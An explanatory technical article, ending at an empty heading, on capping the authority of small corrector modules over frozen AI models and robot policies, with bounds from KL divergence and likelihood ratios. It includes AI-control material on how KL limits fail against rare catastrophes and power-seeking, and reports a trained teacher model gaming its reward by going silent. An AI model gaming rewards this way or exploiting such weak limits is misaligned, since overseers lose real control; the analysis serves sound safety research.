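# Limiting the authority of a small corrector placed over a frozen AI model

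## What a corrector is and what its authority consists of

A corrector is a small module that changes or blocks what a much larger AI model, the base model, would otherwise do. The base model is frozen, which means that its weights, the billions of numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, no longer change. Most correctors are themselves trained, so a corrector that can improve a powerful model's behaviour can also make it worse if its own training went wrong. A corrector's authority is how far it can change the base model's behaviour. The term comes from flight control, where it means the share of control movement that an automatic system can command. According to the US Navy training manual *Aviation Electrician's Mate 3&2*, the stabilising actuators of one helicopter have 10 percent authority.

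Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2025) built a typical example in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*. They attached two small modules to Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion weights that its makers had tuned to be helpful without any explicit safety training. The first module reads the model's internal state as it processes a request and classes the request as safe or unsafe. If the request is classed as unsafe, the second module takes over the scoring of each next word; otherwise it stays idle. Each module adds less than one percent to the computation needed to run the base model. With the modules attached, Zephyr's score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a grading scheme for the answers, fell from 0.58 to 0.04, where lower is safer.

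Further training of Zephyr itself also lowered the score to 0.04, but it reduced Zephyr's performance more on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following marked out of ten. Retraining lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.07 to 6.37, while adding the two modules lowered it only to 6.89.

### Why freeze the large model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. To make a model refuse harmful requests, for example, its developers collect such requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the weights until the model produces refusals of that kind. Larger models take more resources to fine-tune. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares its seven-billion-parameter corrector with two standard ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on human preferences (a parameter is any number that training can adjust, such as a weight). Those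 methods involved 11.25 and 22.5 times as many parameters in training, and the resources needed to train the corrector stayed the same whatever model it served. When someone finds a new way to trick the model, or a customer wants a different policy, developers must also retrain and redeploy the whole model, as Krishna and colleagues point out.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to change. Researchers call this the safety tax, which *SAVeR²* (2026) defines as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists translation, reading comprehension and general question answering as other abilities that may suffer.

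The size of the tax depends a good deal on how the model is fine-tuned. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ordinary safety fine-tuning made a reasoning model safer but worse at reasoning, while a refined version of the training data kept the reasoning intact. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that the tax disappears under low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices to add to each. But when Kishore (2026), in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, used LoRA to fix factual and arithmetical errors in a small Google model, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 62.5 to 32 percent. The tax is therefore not inevitable, but developers have to measure it each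 time. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely benign data raised a model's rate of harmful responses from under 5 percent to over 40.

One benefit of freezing the base model is that switching off the corrector restores the original model. Kishore argues that a frozen model has nothing to forget. This is true of the weights, but not necessarily of the combined system that people use while the corrector is running.

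### Four places to attach a corrector

The simplest place for a corrector to intervene is the action. A policy is a rule that takes a situation and returns an action. In Lunar Lander, a small video game that researchers use as a test bed, the policy takes the craft's position, speed and tilt and returns which engines to fire. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by having it play, giving it points for a landing and deducting them for a crash, and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, trained a copilot for this game that receives the state of the craft and the action the pilot chose, and either lets that action through or substitutes another. Their pilots were simulated humans rather than frozen models, but the arrangement is the same. A gentler design, called a residual policy, adds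 to the action instead of replacing it. If the base policy outputs 10 newtons of thrust, the residual policy might add or subtract one.

A language model is also a policy. Its actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time ("unfreeze" might be written as "un" and then "freeze"). For each token, every layer of the network computes an activation, a list of numbers. Gemma 4 E2B, the model Kishore worked with, has 35 layers, and each activation holds 1,536 numbers. The model uses the last activation to compute its logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities. If there were only two candidate tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, the first would have a probability of about 88 percent. Raising the second logit by 2 would make the two tokens equally likely.

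That last step is the second place where a corrector can attach. Kishore's module has 34 million parameters, 0.73 percent of the base model's text weights. It reads the final activation and produces 262,144 adjustments, one per token in the vocabulary, which the system adds to the logits before choosing a token.

Steering intervenes further upstream, in the activations. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write the intervention as

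$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ is a fixed direction of length one (pointing towards toxic text, for instance), $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, negative to push away, and $m_t$ is a switch that is 1 when the system steers that token and 0 when it doesn't. The remaining layers then process the altered activation as if the model had computed it unaided. A small push can therefore have large consequences, or hardly any, depending on what those layers do with it.

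Finally, a corrector can act on the finished answer. Aligner, the corrector that Ji and colleagues built, reads the user's question and the base model's answer and writes a revised answer. It needs no access to the base model's weights or activations, so one trained Aligner could serve eleven different models, including GPT-4. The seven-billion-parameter version was as big as some of the models it corrected, so "small" is relative here. Modules that block answers also belong in this group, though some act on the request before the base model writes anything.

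### Five ways to limit it

A size limit caps how large a single correction can be. Size might be measured in newtons for a robot, or as the length of the added vector for an activation. For probabilities, the usual measure is KL divergence, the average log likelihood ratio under the corrected distribution. It is zero when the corrector changes nothing. If the base model gives "yes" and "no" 50 percent each and the corrector shifts them to 90 and 10, "yes" becomes 1.8 times as likely as before and "no" 0.2 times as likely. Weighting the natural logarithms of those ratios by the new probabilities and adding them gives about 0.37 nats.

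A direction limit fixes which way the corrector can push, but not how hard. In the steering formula, $v$ sets this direction, so the corrector can move along only one line in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

A trigger is a condition that must hold before the corrector may act. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) separates the trigger from the size of the correction. A classifier first determines whether the input concerns shutting the model down. The system proceeds only if it does and a correction is warranted. It then tries up to five steering strengths and picks the smallest one that changes the response enough.

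Designers can also restrict which choices the corrector may make. Aliev and colleagues attached a side network, 3 to 4 percent of the base model's size, that can only send a prompt to a refusal or leave the base model to answer it. On models that fine-tuning had made less safe, the rate of harmful responses fell from between 19 and 31 percent to below 1 percent, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within one percent of its earlier level on average.

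A cumulative budget caps the total intervention over a whole answer or episode. Tan and colleagues gave their copilot a fixed number of overrides per flight. It could substitute any action until the overrides ran out, after which only the pilot's actions went through. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) sets its budget in KL divergence. Each token gets an allowance, the allowances add up to a chosen total, and any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. The method is meant to stop a large model from reciting copyrighted books, so it measures divergence from a small model trained on openly licensed text, and the budget keeps the large model close to the small one. A corrector would use the same budgeting method but measure divergence from the base model.

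Some budgets limit only an average. Eshraghi and colleagues set the expected share of tokens that the system steers, so it may steer a larger share in a particular answer. A hard cap like the copilot's applies to every flight.

These limits are independent, and real systems combine them in very different ways. A dash in the table means the system has no limit of that kind.

| System | Size of one correction | Direction | Trigger | Permitted choices | Budget |
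|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, full strength | – | – | Request classed as unsafe | – | – |
| Aliev and colleagues | – | – | Prompt scored as harmful | Refuse or leave alone | – |
| Tan and colleagues, hard budget | – | – | – | – | Fixed number of overrides |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | Fixed strength | One direction | Per-token gate | – | Average share of tokens |
| Kishore | Penalty during training only | – | – | – | – |

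A correction can thus be small and constant, like a residual policy that trims every action by a newton, or rare and total, like the copilot's. The Apple system is of the second kind. At full strength, the module's scores replace the base model's logits whenever the classifier fires. Krishna and colleagues also tested the same type of module without the classifier, blending it into every answer. At the best blend they found, it cut the StrongREJECT score by 45 percent and kept 91 percent of the MT-Bench score. With the classifier and a full-strength blend, it cut the StrongREJECT score by 93 percent and kept 98 percent of the MT-Bench score. The full-strength correction did little harm to general performance because most ordinary requests didn't trigger it.

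A corrector limited in one respect may compensate in another. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a study of steering at randomly chosen tokens, found that strength and the share of tokens steered can substitute for each other, and that a modest increase in strength recovers the effect of denser steering. The choice of which tokens to steer also matters. When Eshraghi and colleagues varied only this choice, holding direction, strength and budget equal, the methods that picked tokens by how far the text had strayed from the target shifted behaviour the most. Capping any one quantity is therefore not enough to cap a corrector's authority.

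### Few parameters, much authority

A module with a thousandth of the base model's parameters can do more than a thousandth of the damage, so small size does not count as a sixth limit.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports raising a seven-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76 to 91 percent by training a module of just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Each number scales a fixed pattern of changes spread across the network's weight matrices. Thirteen numbers could hardly store the mathematics, so the most likely explanation is that the base model could already do most of it and the module amplified that ability. The paper also reports that larger models need smaller updates to get near their best performance. If that holds generally, a module of a given size gains authority as base models grow.

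A small module can do harm just as easily. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes and then asked it questions unrelated to code. With low-rank adapters, 3.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning broadly hostile or harmful. With full fine-tuning of every weight on the same data, 0.3 percent were. The adapters had fewer trainable parameters but did more damage, apparently because switching on a bad character the model already contained was an easier way to meet the training goal than learning only to write insecure code. The evidence comes from one family of models, and other kinds of harmful data did cause broad misalignment under full fine-tuning.

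A module's position matters more than its size. In Kishore's experiments, a LoRA adapter halved the MMLU score, while a logit corrector with five times as many parameters left it unchanged. A module even smaller than the adapter, 0.034 percent the size of the base model, sat at the seventh layer with about 27 layers after it. After a round of preference training, MMLU dropped to 13 percent. This was a single run on 30 questions and its logs no longer exist, so the number deserves little weight, but a plausible explanation is that the disturbance carries through all the later layers.

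### Two questions about any limit

We can ask whether a limit lets the corrector do enough to fix the base model's faults, and whether it lets the corrector do too little to cause harm. A good answer to one question tells you little about the other, though people confuse them because both concern how much the corrector is allowed to do.

A corrector with enough authority to fix a fault may still fail to fix it. On a 60-question exam, the Gemma model got 7 answers right by itself, 32 with Kishore's corrector and 50 with LoRA, even though all 60 questions had appeared in the training data. Kishore's corrector had no hard cap when it ran, so a tight limit can't explain the shortfall. The cause may have been the training or where the corrector was attached. When a limited corrector underperforms, one therefore has to ask whether a looser limit would have helped.

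A cap on the size of a shift or on the total budget limits only distance. The shift that turns a dangerous answer into a refusal may be exactly as long as the reverse shift, in which case a cap that allows one also allows the other. Restricting the choices a corrector can make can rule out the harmful shift while still allowing the helpful one. Both the Apple system and the side network of Aliev and colleagues cut dangerous answers dramatically, but they differ in the harm they could do if their training went badly wrong. The side network could refuse everything, refuse the wrong people, or let every request through and leave the base model as unsafe as before, but it could not write a harmful answer of its own. The Apple module could write anything once its classifier fired.

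## What a limit on probabilities guarantees over one token and over a long answer

Suppose a corrector adds a number to each of a language model's logits, and a hard rule keeps each number between −B and B. The rule holds however badly the corrector was trained, and simple algebra converts it into a guarantee about the model's output. The guarantee is tight for a single token but weakens over a long answer, at a rate that depends on whether it is measured in likelihood ratios or KL divergence.

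### One token

Write $p(v)$ for the base model's probability of token $v$, and $\delta_v$ for the number the corrector adds to that token's logit. To get probabilities, the model raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The corrected probability is therefore

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{\delta_v}}{\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\delta_u}}$$

The numerator multiplies $p(v)$ by a factor between $e^{-B}$ and $e^{B}$. The denominator is an average of such factors, so it lies in the same range. The ratio $q(v)/p(v)$ therefore lies between $e^{-2B}$ and $e^{2B}$. With B = 0.1, $e^{2B}$ is about 1.22, so a token that had a 10 percent probability stays between 8.2 and 12.2 percent.

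The bound on KL divergence takes one more step. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves it by switching the correction on gradually. Let $p_t$ be the distribution after the corrector has applied a fraction $t$ of every shift, so that $p_0$ is the base model and $p_1$ is the corrected one. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(\delta)\,dt \;\le\; \frac{B^2}{2}$$

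where Var is the variance of the shifts, the average squared distance from their mean. Numbers that all lie between −B and B have a variance of at most B², which they reach when half sit at each end, and the integral of $t$ from 0 to 1 supplies the factor of one half. (The paper writes out the reverse divergence, averaged under the base model. The bound is the same, because undoing a correction is itself a correction of the same size.) With B = 0.1 the corrected model stays within 0.005 nats of the base model at that token.

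These formulas assume that the system samples at temperature 1. Many systems divide the logits by a temperature before converting them to probabilities, to make the output more or less random. At a temperature of 0.5, a cap of 0.1 acts like a cap of 0.2, and the KL bound quadruples. A system that always takes the top-scoring token has a temperature of zero, and the guarantee disappears because a shift of 0.001 can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model writes.

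Small shifts guarantee a small KL, but the converse is false. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) notes that changes to rare tokens can add arbitrarily little KL. For example, raising the logit of a one-in-a-million token by 5 makes it 148 times as likely, yet the KL is only about 0.0006 nats, roughly an eighth of the KL that the cap of 0.1 allows. A small KL therefore does not rule out a large increase in the chance of a rare and terrible output.

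### A cap too small to help

Suppose a base model gives a harmful token a probability of 99 percent and a refusal 1 percent, so the odds are 99 to 1 against refusing. A capped corrector can at most lower the harmful token's logit by B and raise the refusal's by B, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^{2B}$. To make the two equally likely, $e^{2B}$ must reach 99, which requires a B of about 2.3. For the model to refuse 99 percent of the time, B must be 4.6. With B = 0.1, the chance of a refusal rises from 1 percent to 1.2 percent.

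A cap of 2.3 is much weaker than a cap of 0.1. It lets any token become up to 99 times as likely and allows up to 2.6 nats of KL divergence at each step. A faulty corrector could also lower a model's refusal rate from 99 percent to 50 percent under this cap.

One option is to allow large shifts at only a few tokens. This may suit refusals, since earlier work cited in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training can act mainly on the opening tokens of a response. The maximum KL divergence from a single shift of 2.3 is about the same as from 500 shifts of 0.1, though the two are far from equivalent.

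### Five hundred tokens

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before, so the answer's likelihood ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each token's ratio is at most $e^{2B}$, the ratio for T tokens is at most $e^{2BT}$. With B = 0.1 and 500 tokens, this limit is $e^{100}$, a 44-digit number that is too large to be useful.

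KL divergence grows much more slowly. By the chain rule, the KL of the whole answer equals the expected total of the KL at each token, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each token contributes at most B²/2, which is 0.005 when B = 0.1, so the total for 500 tokens is at most 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 nats.

The two figures differ so much because the first is for the most favoured answer, in which the chosen token gets the corrector's largest boost 500 times in a row, while the second is for an average answer. Making some tokens more likely makes others less likely, and most of these gains and losses cancel over an average answer.

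To see what 2.5 nats permits, sort all possible answers into harmful and harmless. Sorting outcomes into groups can never increase the KL between two distributions, a fact known as the data processing inequality. If the base model gives a harmful answer with probability $r$ and the corrected system with probability $h$, then

$$h\ln\frac{h}{r} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-r} \;\le\; 2.5$$

For $r$ equal to one in a million, the largest $h$ that satisfies this is about 0.22. If the base model gives an answer one time in a million, a system whose answers average 2.5 nats from the base model's could give it about 22 percent of the time.

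The 22 percent figure is a ceiling, and a given corrector may fall far short of it. To reach it, a corrector has to make one enormous change, such as adding 12.5 to the logit of a rare opening word that leads to the harmful answer. A cap of 0.1 on each token forbids this, so the corrector has to make many small changes in the same direction. Suppose an answer contains 500 choices between two equally likely words, A and B, and counts as harmful if A comes up at least 303 times. About one in a million of the base model's answers is harmful. A corrector that always favours A by the full 0.1 turns each 50–50 choice into 55–45, which raises the rate of harmful answers to about 0.65 percent. This uses almost exactly 2.5 nats and makes a harmful answer several thousand times as likely.

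The per-token cap also allows a better proof. It keeps the log likelihood ratio of nearly every answer close to the average, and a standard inequality for sums of bounded steps (Azuma–Hoeffding) then shows that no corrector with B = 0.1 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event above about 2 percent in 500 tokens. Data privacy researchers add up the same sort of steps, because each answer drawn from a confidential database leaks a little information. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) analyzes "bounded-range" steps, in which the log ratios all fall within a band of fixed width, the same condition that a logit cap enforces.

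A cap on each token and a cap on the total limit different things, and a corrector with both is safer than a corrector with only one. But 22 percent and 2 percent are both high for an event that used to happen once in a million answers, and the risk grows with the length of the answer. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes 13.8 nats. At 0.005 nats per token, the allowance reaches 13.8 nats after about 2,800 tokens, which is not long for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Over 2,800 two-way choices, the same small nudge of 0.1 would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 70 percent.

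### Capping every answer or capping the average

A cap on the likelihood ratio of whole answers gives a much stronger guarantee. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) prove in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that if no answer becomes more than C times as likely as it was under a reference model, no group of answers does either, because a group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities. This holds for every group, so nobody has to identify the dangerous one in advance. With a cap of 100, a group that had a one in a million chance under the reference model has at most a one in ten thousand chance.

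Their second lemma shows that a KL divergence of K gives nearly the same protection as a ratio cap of $e^K$, but only if the log ratio rarely strays far from its average. The bound must also include the probability that it does stray, which can be nearly the whole risk for a rare disaster. The table compares the two kinds of cap for a harmful event that the reference model produces once in a million answers.

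| Budget in nats | Highest chance if the budget caps the log ratio of every answer | Highest chance if it caps only the average (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 1.2 percent |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 9.5 percent |
| 2.5 | 12 in a million | 22 percent |
| 5 | 148 in a million | 41 percent |
| 10 | 2.2 percent | 76 percent |

One reason to use KL instead of a ratio cap is that the cap also restricts good changes, and restricts them most where the base model behaves worst. If the base model refuses a dangerous request one time in a million, a cap of 100 lets the corrector raise that only to one time in ten thousand, which is still too rare to help.

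In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) show how to set the size of the cap from data. They start with a safe policy and a newer, better-performing policy of unknown safety. They cap the new policy's probability for each action at C times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. To choose C, they take a record of which of the safe policy's actions caused harm and reweight each case by how much more likely the new policy would make it. They raise C from a very low value and stop before the estimated harm exceeds the level the user has declared acceptable. In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in a puzzle modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, over 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the puzzle's rules. A moderate cap kept that rate down and gave slightly better final results,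 probably because the search wasted fewer trials.

The guarantee covers average harm across all requests, so it gives little assurance about any one request. It also suits common harms better than rare ones, because the calculation assumes that the next, unseen case will go wrong. Certifying a harm rate of one in a million therefore takes at least about a million recorded cases.

### Staying close to a trusted model

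All these bounds measure distance from a reference model, which can be any model. In *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* (2024), Bostock proposed using a weaker model that people already trust as the reference. His method blends the trusted model's token probabilities with those of a powerful model of unknown safety, using as much of the powerful model as possible while the KL from the trusted model stays under a fixed limit. By the data processing inequality, the same KL limit applies to everything that follows from the text, including whether an attempt to seize power succeeds.

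Bostock acknowledged that this guarantees little. For a rare catastrophe, the highest probability the limit allows is roughly the KL limit divided by the logarithm of one over the trusted model's probability of causing it. Logarithms grow slowly, so making the trusted model safer hardly helps. With a limit of 2.5 nats, if the trusted model causes a catastrophe once in a million times, the ceiling is 22 percent. If it were a million times safer, the ceiling would still be 10 percent. Bostock concluded that precautions that work against the weaker model might not work against the combination.

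The toy experiment in the same post tested usefulness, not safety. Bostock trained one small network to predict the next item of a sequence and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximize a reward that ran from 0 to 5. The experiment measured how much reward a blend of the two could earn at each distance from the predictor. Even the theoretical best levelled off well below what the second network earned alone, because the predictor assigned high probability to items that were no better than random for the reward. With an untrained network in the predictor's place, the best possible reward came close to the maximum. So a confident reference model can reduce the reward available under a KL limit without making the limit any safer. At small distances, the trained predictor did better than the untrained one, for reasons Bostock could not explain.

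A reader replied that the fault lies in KL itself. If the trusted model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, making the stabbing certain produces a KL divergence equal to the logarithm of a trillion, which is under 28 nats. The reader suggested excluding improbable actions by letting the powerful model choose only among the trusted model's most likely actions, those that together make up 98 percent of its probability. The reader argued that if the trusted model never gives a deadly action more than a 1 percent chance, the powerful model can then never take one.

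Excluding rare actions is the right idea, but the rule as stated can still let them through. If the trusted model spreads its probability over 200 actions at half a percent each, 196 of them make the list, and the deadly one may well be among them. A minimum probability for each action would fix this. Language models have a worse problem, because excluding improbable tokens does not exclude improbable answers. In the example of the 500 two-way choices, every word had a 50 percent chance, so no token-by-token rule would have removed any of them, yet the corrector made a one-in-a-million pattern thousands of times as likely.

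Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a further weakness that comes from how trusted models are trained. A language model imitates the people who wrote its training text, but it can't be certain what those people would never do, so it has to give some probability to behaviour that none of them would show, especially simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations. KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do, so a policy can stay close to the imitator and behave nothing like the people. If people never do something and the imitator gives it a 0.1 percent chance, a copy of the imitator is zero nats from the imitator and infinitely far from the people.

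One experiment shows how a trained policy uses up a KL budget. The language model Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a policy built on Mixtral and trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, which is an imperfect measure of good teaching. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The network's design guaranteed that the teacher's total KL from plain Mixtral stayed within a limit of either 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

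With 20 nats, the trained teacher said nothing. It used much of its KL budget in the first few turns to make silence likely. After that, staying silent added little KL, because once a transcript consists of blank turns, plain Mixtral also predicts that the next turn will be blank. With 10 nats, the policy did this less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral's to the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, and so less KL per token, empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL rather than KL per token.

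This is also the best evidence for a suspicion raised in reply to the forum question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*: that a KL penalty keeps a model's sentences sounding natural but does little to constrain its long-term plans. A change of plan may need only a few unlikely tokens, and the natural-sounding text that carries it out adds almost nothing to the penalty.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues replace the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator considers every model of the people it imitates that remains plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. An action that even one plausible model rules out therefore gets zero probability. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. They prove that, with high probability, any policy within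 a given budget of this cautious imitator is also within that budget of the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator for a real language model.

### How Anchored Decoding spends a budget

Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, applies a KL budget to full-size models. It is designed to prevent a large model from copying books by keeping it close to a small one. At each token, the system picks the distribution closest to the large model that is still within that token's KL limit from the small model. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, which is equivalent to a weighted average of their logits, so the system only has to solve for one weight per token.

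This stays within the overall budget, again by the chain rule. If no token exceeds its allowance and the allowances add up to K, the whole text is within K of the small model.

Unused allowance carries over, so if each token adds 1 nat and the first uses 0.2, the second may use 1.8. He et al. also reduce the starting budget according to the prompt. They compare the probabilities the two models assign to each prompt token, average the five largest log ratios in favour of the large model, and subtract that average from the budget before generation begins. If the prompt quotes the opening of a famous novel, the budget starts below zero, and the small model writes alone until enough allowance has accrued. This matters because copying tends to start early in an answer.

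Tests of the method used excerpts from 16 novels and six pairs of models. Strong protection was defined as closing at least 75 percent of the gap in copying between the large model and the small one. When a small model with 1.8 billion parameters anchored Llama 3.1 70B at that level of protection, the text scored 4.0 out of 5 for fluency, and 53 percent of its factual claims in a separate biography test were correct. The small model alone scored 3.0 for fluency and got 9 percent of claims right. The best rival method that blended two models reached 3.8 and 44 percent. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the large model alone.

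Carrying unused allowance forward gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than either a fixed allowance per token or a single allowance for the whole answer, which let the large model write freely until it was used up. He and colleagues also tried capping the worst-case ratio at each step instead of the average. For a given level of protection, this version produced more fluent but less factually accurate text, so the stronger guarantee is practical.

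The tests used budgets of 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 nats in total, far more than the 2.5 nats of the earlier example. Even the smallest total guarantees nothing against a one-in-a-million event. Copying a long passage word for word is far rarer, though. If the small model gives each token of a 200-token passage a 5 percent chance on average, reproducing the passage with certainty takes about 600 nats, so a budget of 200 limits the chance of a full copy to about a third. A KL budget therefore protects well against long, specific outputs that the reference model would almost never produce, but poorly against short ones, including harmful one-word answers.

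Anchored Decoding also has the advantage that its anchor, the safe model it stays close to, was never trained on the books. A corrector that measures its budget from the frozen base model lacks this advantage, because the budget keeps it close to the model whose faults it is meant to fix.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a way to combine several models when nobody knows which are safe, assuming only that some number of them, s, are. The algorithm picks a model at random and takes a candidate answer from it. It then computes the probability that each model would give that answer, and accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them. An answer that only one model would have written is rarely accepted. If R candidates in a row are rejected, the system declines to answer. The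 chance of an unsafe output is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, which is a ratio cap with the reference chosen automatically. The answers of everyday models may overlap so little that the system often declines, and if all the models give unsafe answers to some request, the combination will too.

### Closeness is not safety

Every guarantee in this section limits how much the corrected system's behaviour can differ from the reference's. If the reference is an unsafe base model, the guarantee preserves its unsafe behaviour as much as any other behaviour. Latif and colleagues make this point about their own method, which trains a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests while pulling its weights back towards their starting values. They write that a bound on how far the weights move can bound the change in the rate of unsafe outputs, but that it limits improvement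 as much as deterioration and is "not a safety certificate".

A limit on KL also restricts both helpful and harmful changes, but the two can require different amounts of KL. Suppose the base model answers some request harmfully 15 percent of the time. Removing every harmful answer while keeping the rest in their old proportions requires 0.16 nats. A bad corrector with the same 0.16 nats could raise the harmful share to 38 percent. If the model instead answers harmfully 99 percent of the time, removing the harm requires 4.6 nats, while making every answer harmful requires only 0.01. A corrector under a tight limit can therefore greatly reduce harm from a model that is already mostly safe, but can do very little for one that is mostly unsafe.

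Staying close to the base model does have benefits. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL between a fine-tuned model and its base, measured on the new task, determines how much of its earlier ability the model forgets. The pull on the weights also seems to have helped in the experiment by Latif and colleagues, which started from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that gave unsafe output in 15.4 percent of responses to harmful requests. Training with the pull lowered this to 9.9 percent, while otherwise identical training without it lowered it only to 13.8 percent. But the reward for refusing made the model safer in the first place, and each kind of training was run only once.

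A KL bound also applies only to the situations in which someone measured the KL. If the KL averages 0.02 nats over a set of prompts, the rate of unsafe answers on those prompts can differ from the base model's by at most 10 percentage points. Latif and colleagues trained their models with a safety instruction in the prompt and tested them without it, so, as they point out, a small KL in training placed no bound on what the models would do in the test. Likewise, a small KL on ordinary requests places no bound on how a corrector behaves during an attack.

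A cap on logits limits probabilities because a known formula converts one to the other. Capping changes to weights or activations does not give a known limit on its own. A steered activation, for example, passes through all the remaining layers before it affects the logits. If those layers turn a shift of length α into a change of at most Lα in any logit, then B = Lα, and all the results for capped logits apply. L is the network's sensitivity, which may be large, may vary from prompt to prompt, and is hard to bound for a real network. Latif and colleagues did not estimate the corresponding constants for their own models. Without such an estimate, a cap on the length of a steering vector or on the movement of the weights limits the corrector without establishing how much the model's output can change.

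## Adding a bounded correction to a robot's actions

A robot's action is a short list of numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. A corrector can add an amount to each number, and a designer can cap the size of that amount. The cap holds at every step, even if the corrector was trained badly. It guarantees much less about where the robot ends up after a hundred steps, because that also depends on how the base policy and the surroundings respond.

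### The first residual policies

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, started from robot controllers that worked in one setting and failed in a slightly different one. One simulated robot pushed a block across a table to a target. When the researchers made the block more slippery, the same controller pushed it off the table. Instead of rewriting the controller, they left it as it was and trained a small neural network to add a correction to each action:

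$$\pi_\theta(s) = \pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state (the positions and speeds of the robot and the block), $\pi(s)$ is the base policy's action, and $f_\theta(s)$ is the correction, computed by a network with weights $\theta$. Training changes only $\theta$. Because the base policy doesn't depend on $\theta$, the training algorithm needs no access to its inner workings, and the base policy can be a hand-written program or a neural network. After a million simulated training steps, the corrected robot got the slippery block to the target, while a policy trained from scratch for the same number of steps never touched the block.

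Reinforcement learning researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a reward, and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Adding a frozen base policy creates a new MDP, the residual MDP, with the transition function

$$T^{(\pi)}(s,a,s') = T(s,\ \pi(s)+a,\ s')$$

In this new MDP, $a$ stands for the correction. If the base action is 0.4 and the correction is −0.1, the world responds as it would to an action of 0.3. If the correction is zero, the world responds as if the base policy were acting alone. For the corrector, then, the base policy is part of the environment, like friction or gravity, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the corrector. (It also means that the corrector faces a complete learning problem with a reward, which bears on whether it could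 come to pursue a goal of its own.)

Silver and colleagues took two precautions to keep training from spoiling a good base policy. They set the last layer of the corrector to zero, so every correction starts at zero. The algorithm also uses a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. An untrained critic's ratings are arbitrary, so they first trained the critic alone until its error fell below a threshold.

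Silver and colleagues let each number in the correction range from −1 to 1, the same range as each number in an action, so the correction could cancel or reverse what the base policy proposed. The corrected policies improved substantially on the originals, but the corrector's role depended on the quality of the base policy. When the base policy is nearly perfect, the corrector only has to make small adjustments, but when it is poor, they suggest, the base actions are merely "hints" about what to try. A tight bound suits small adjustments but may prevent the larger changes that a poor base policy needs.

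### How Policy Decorator limits the correction

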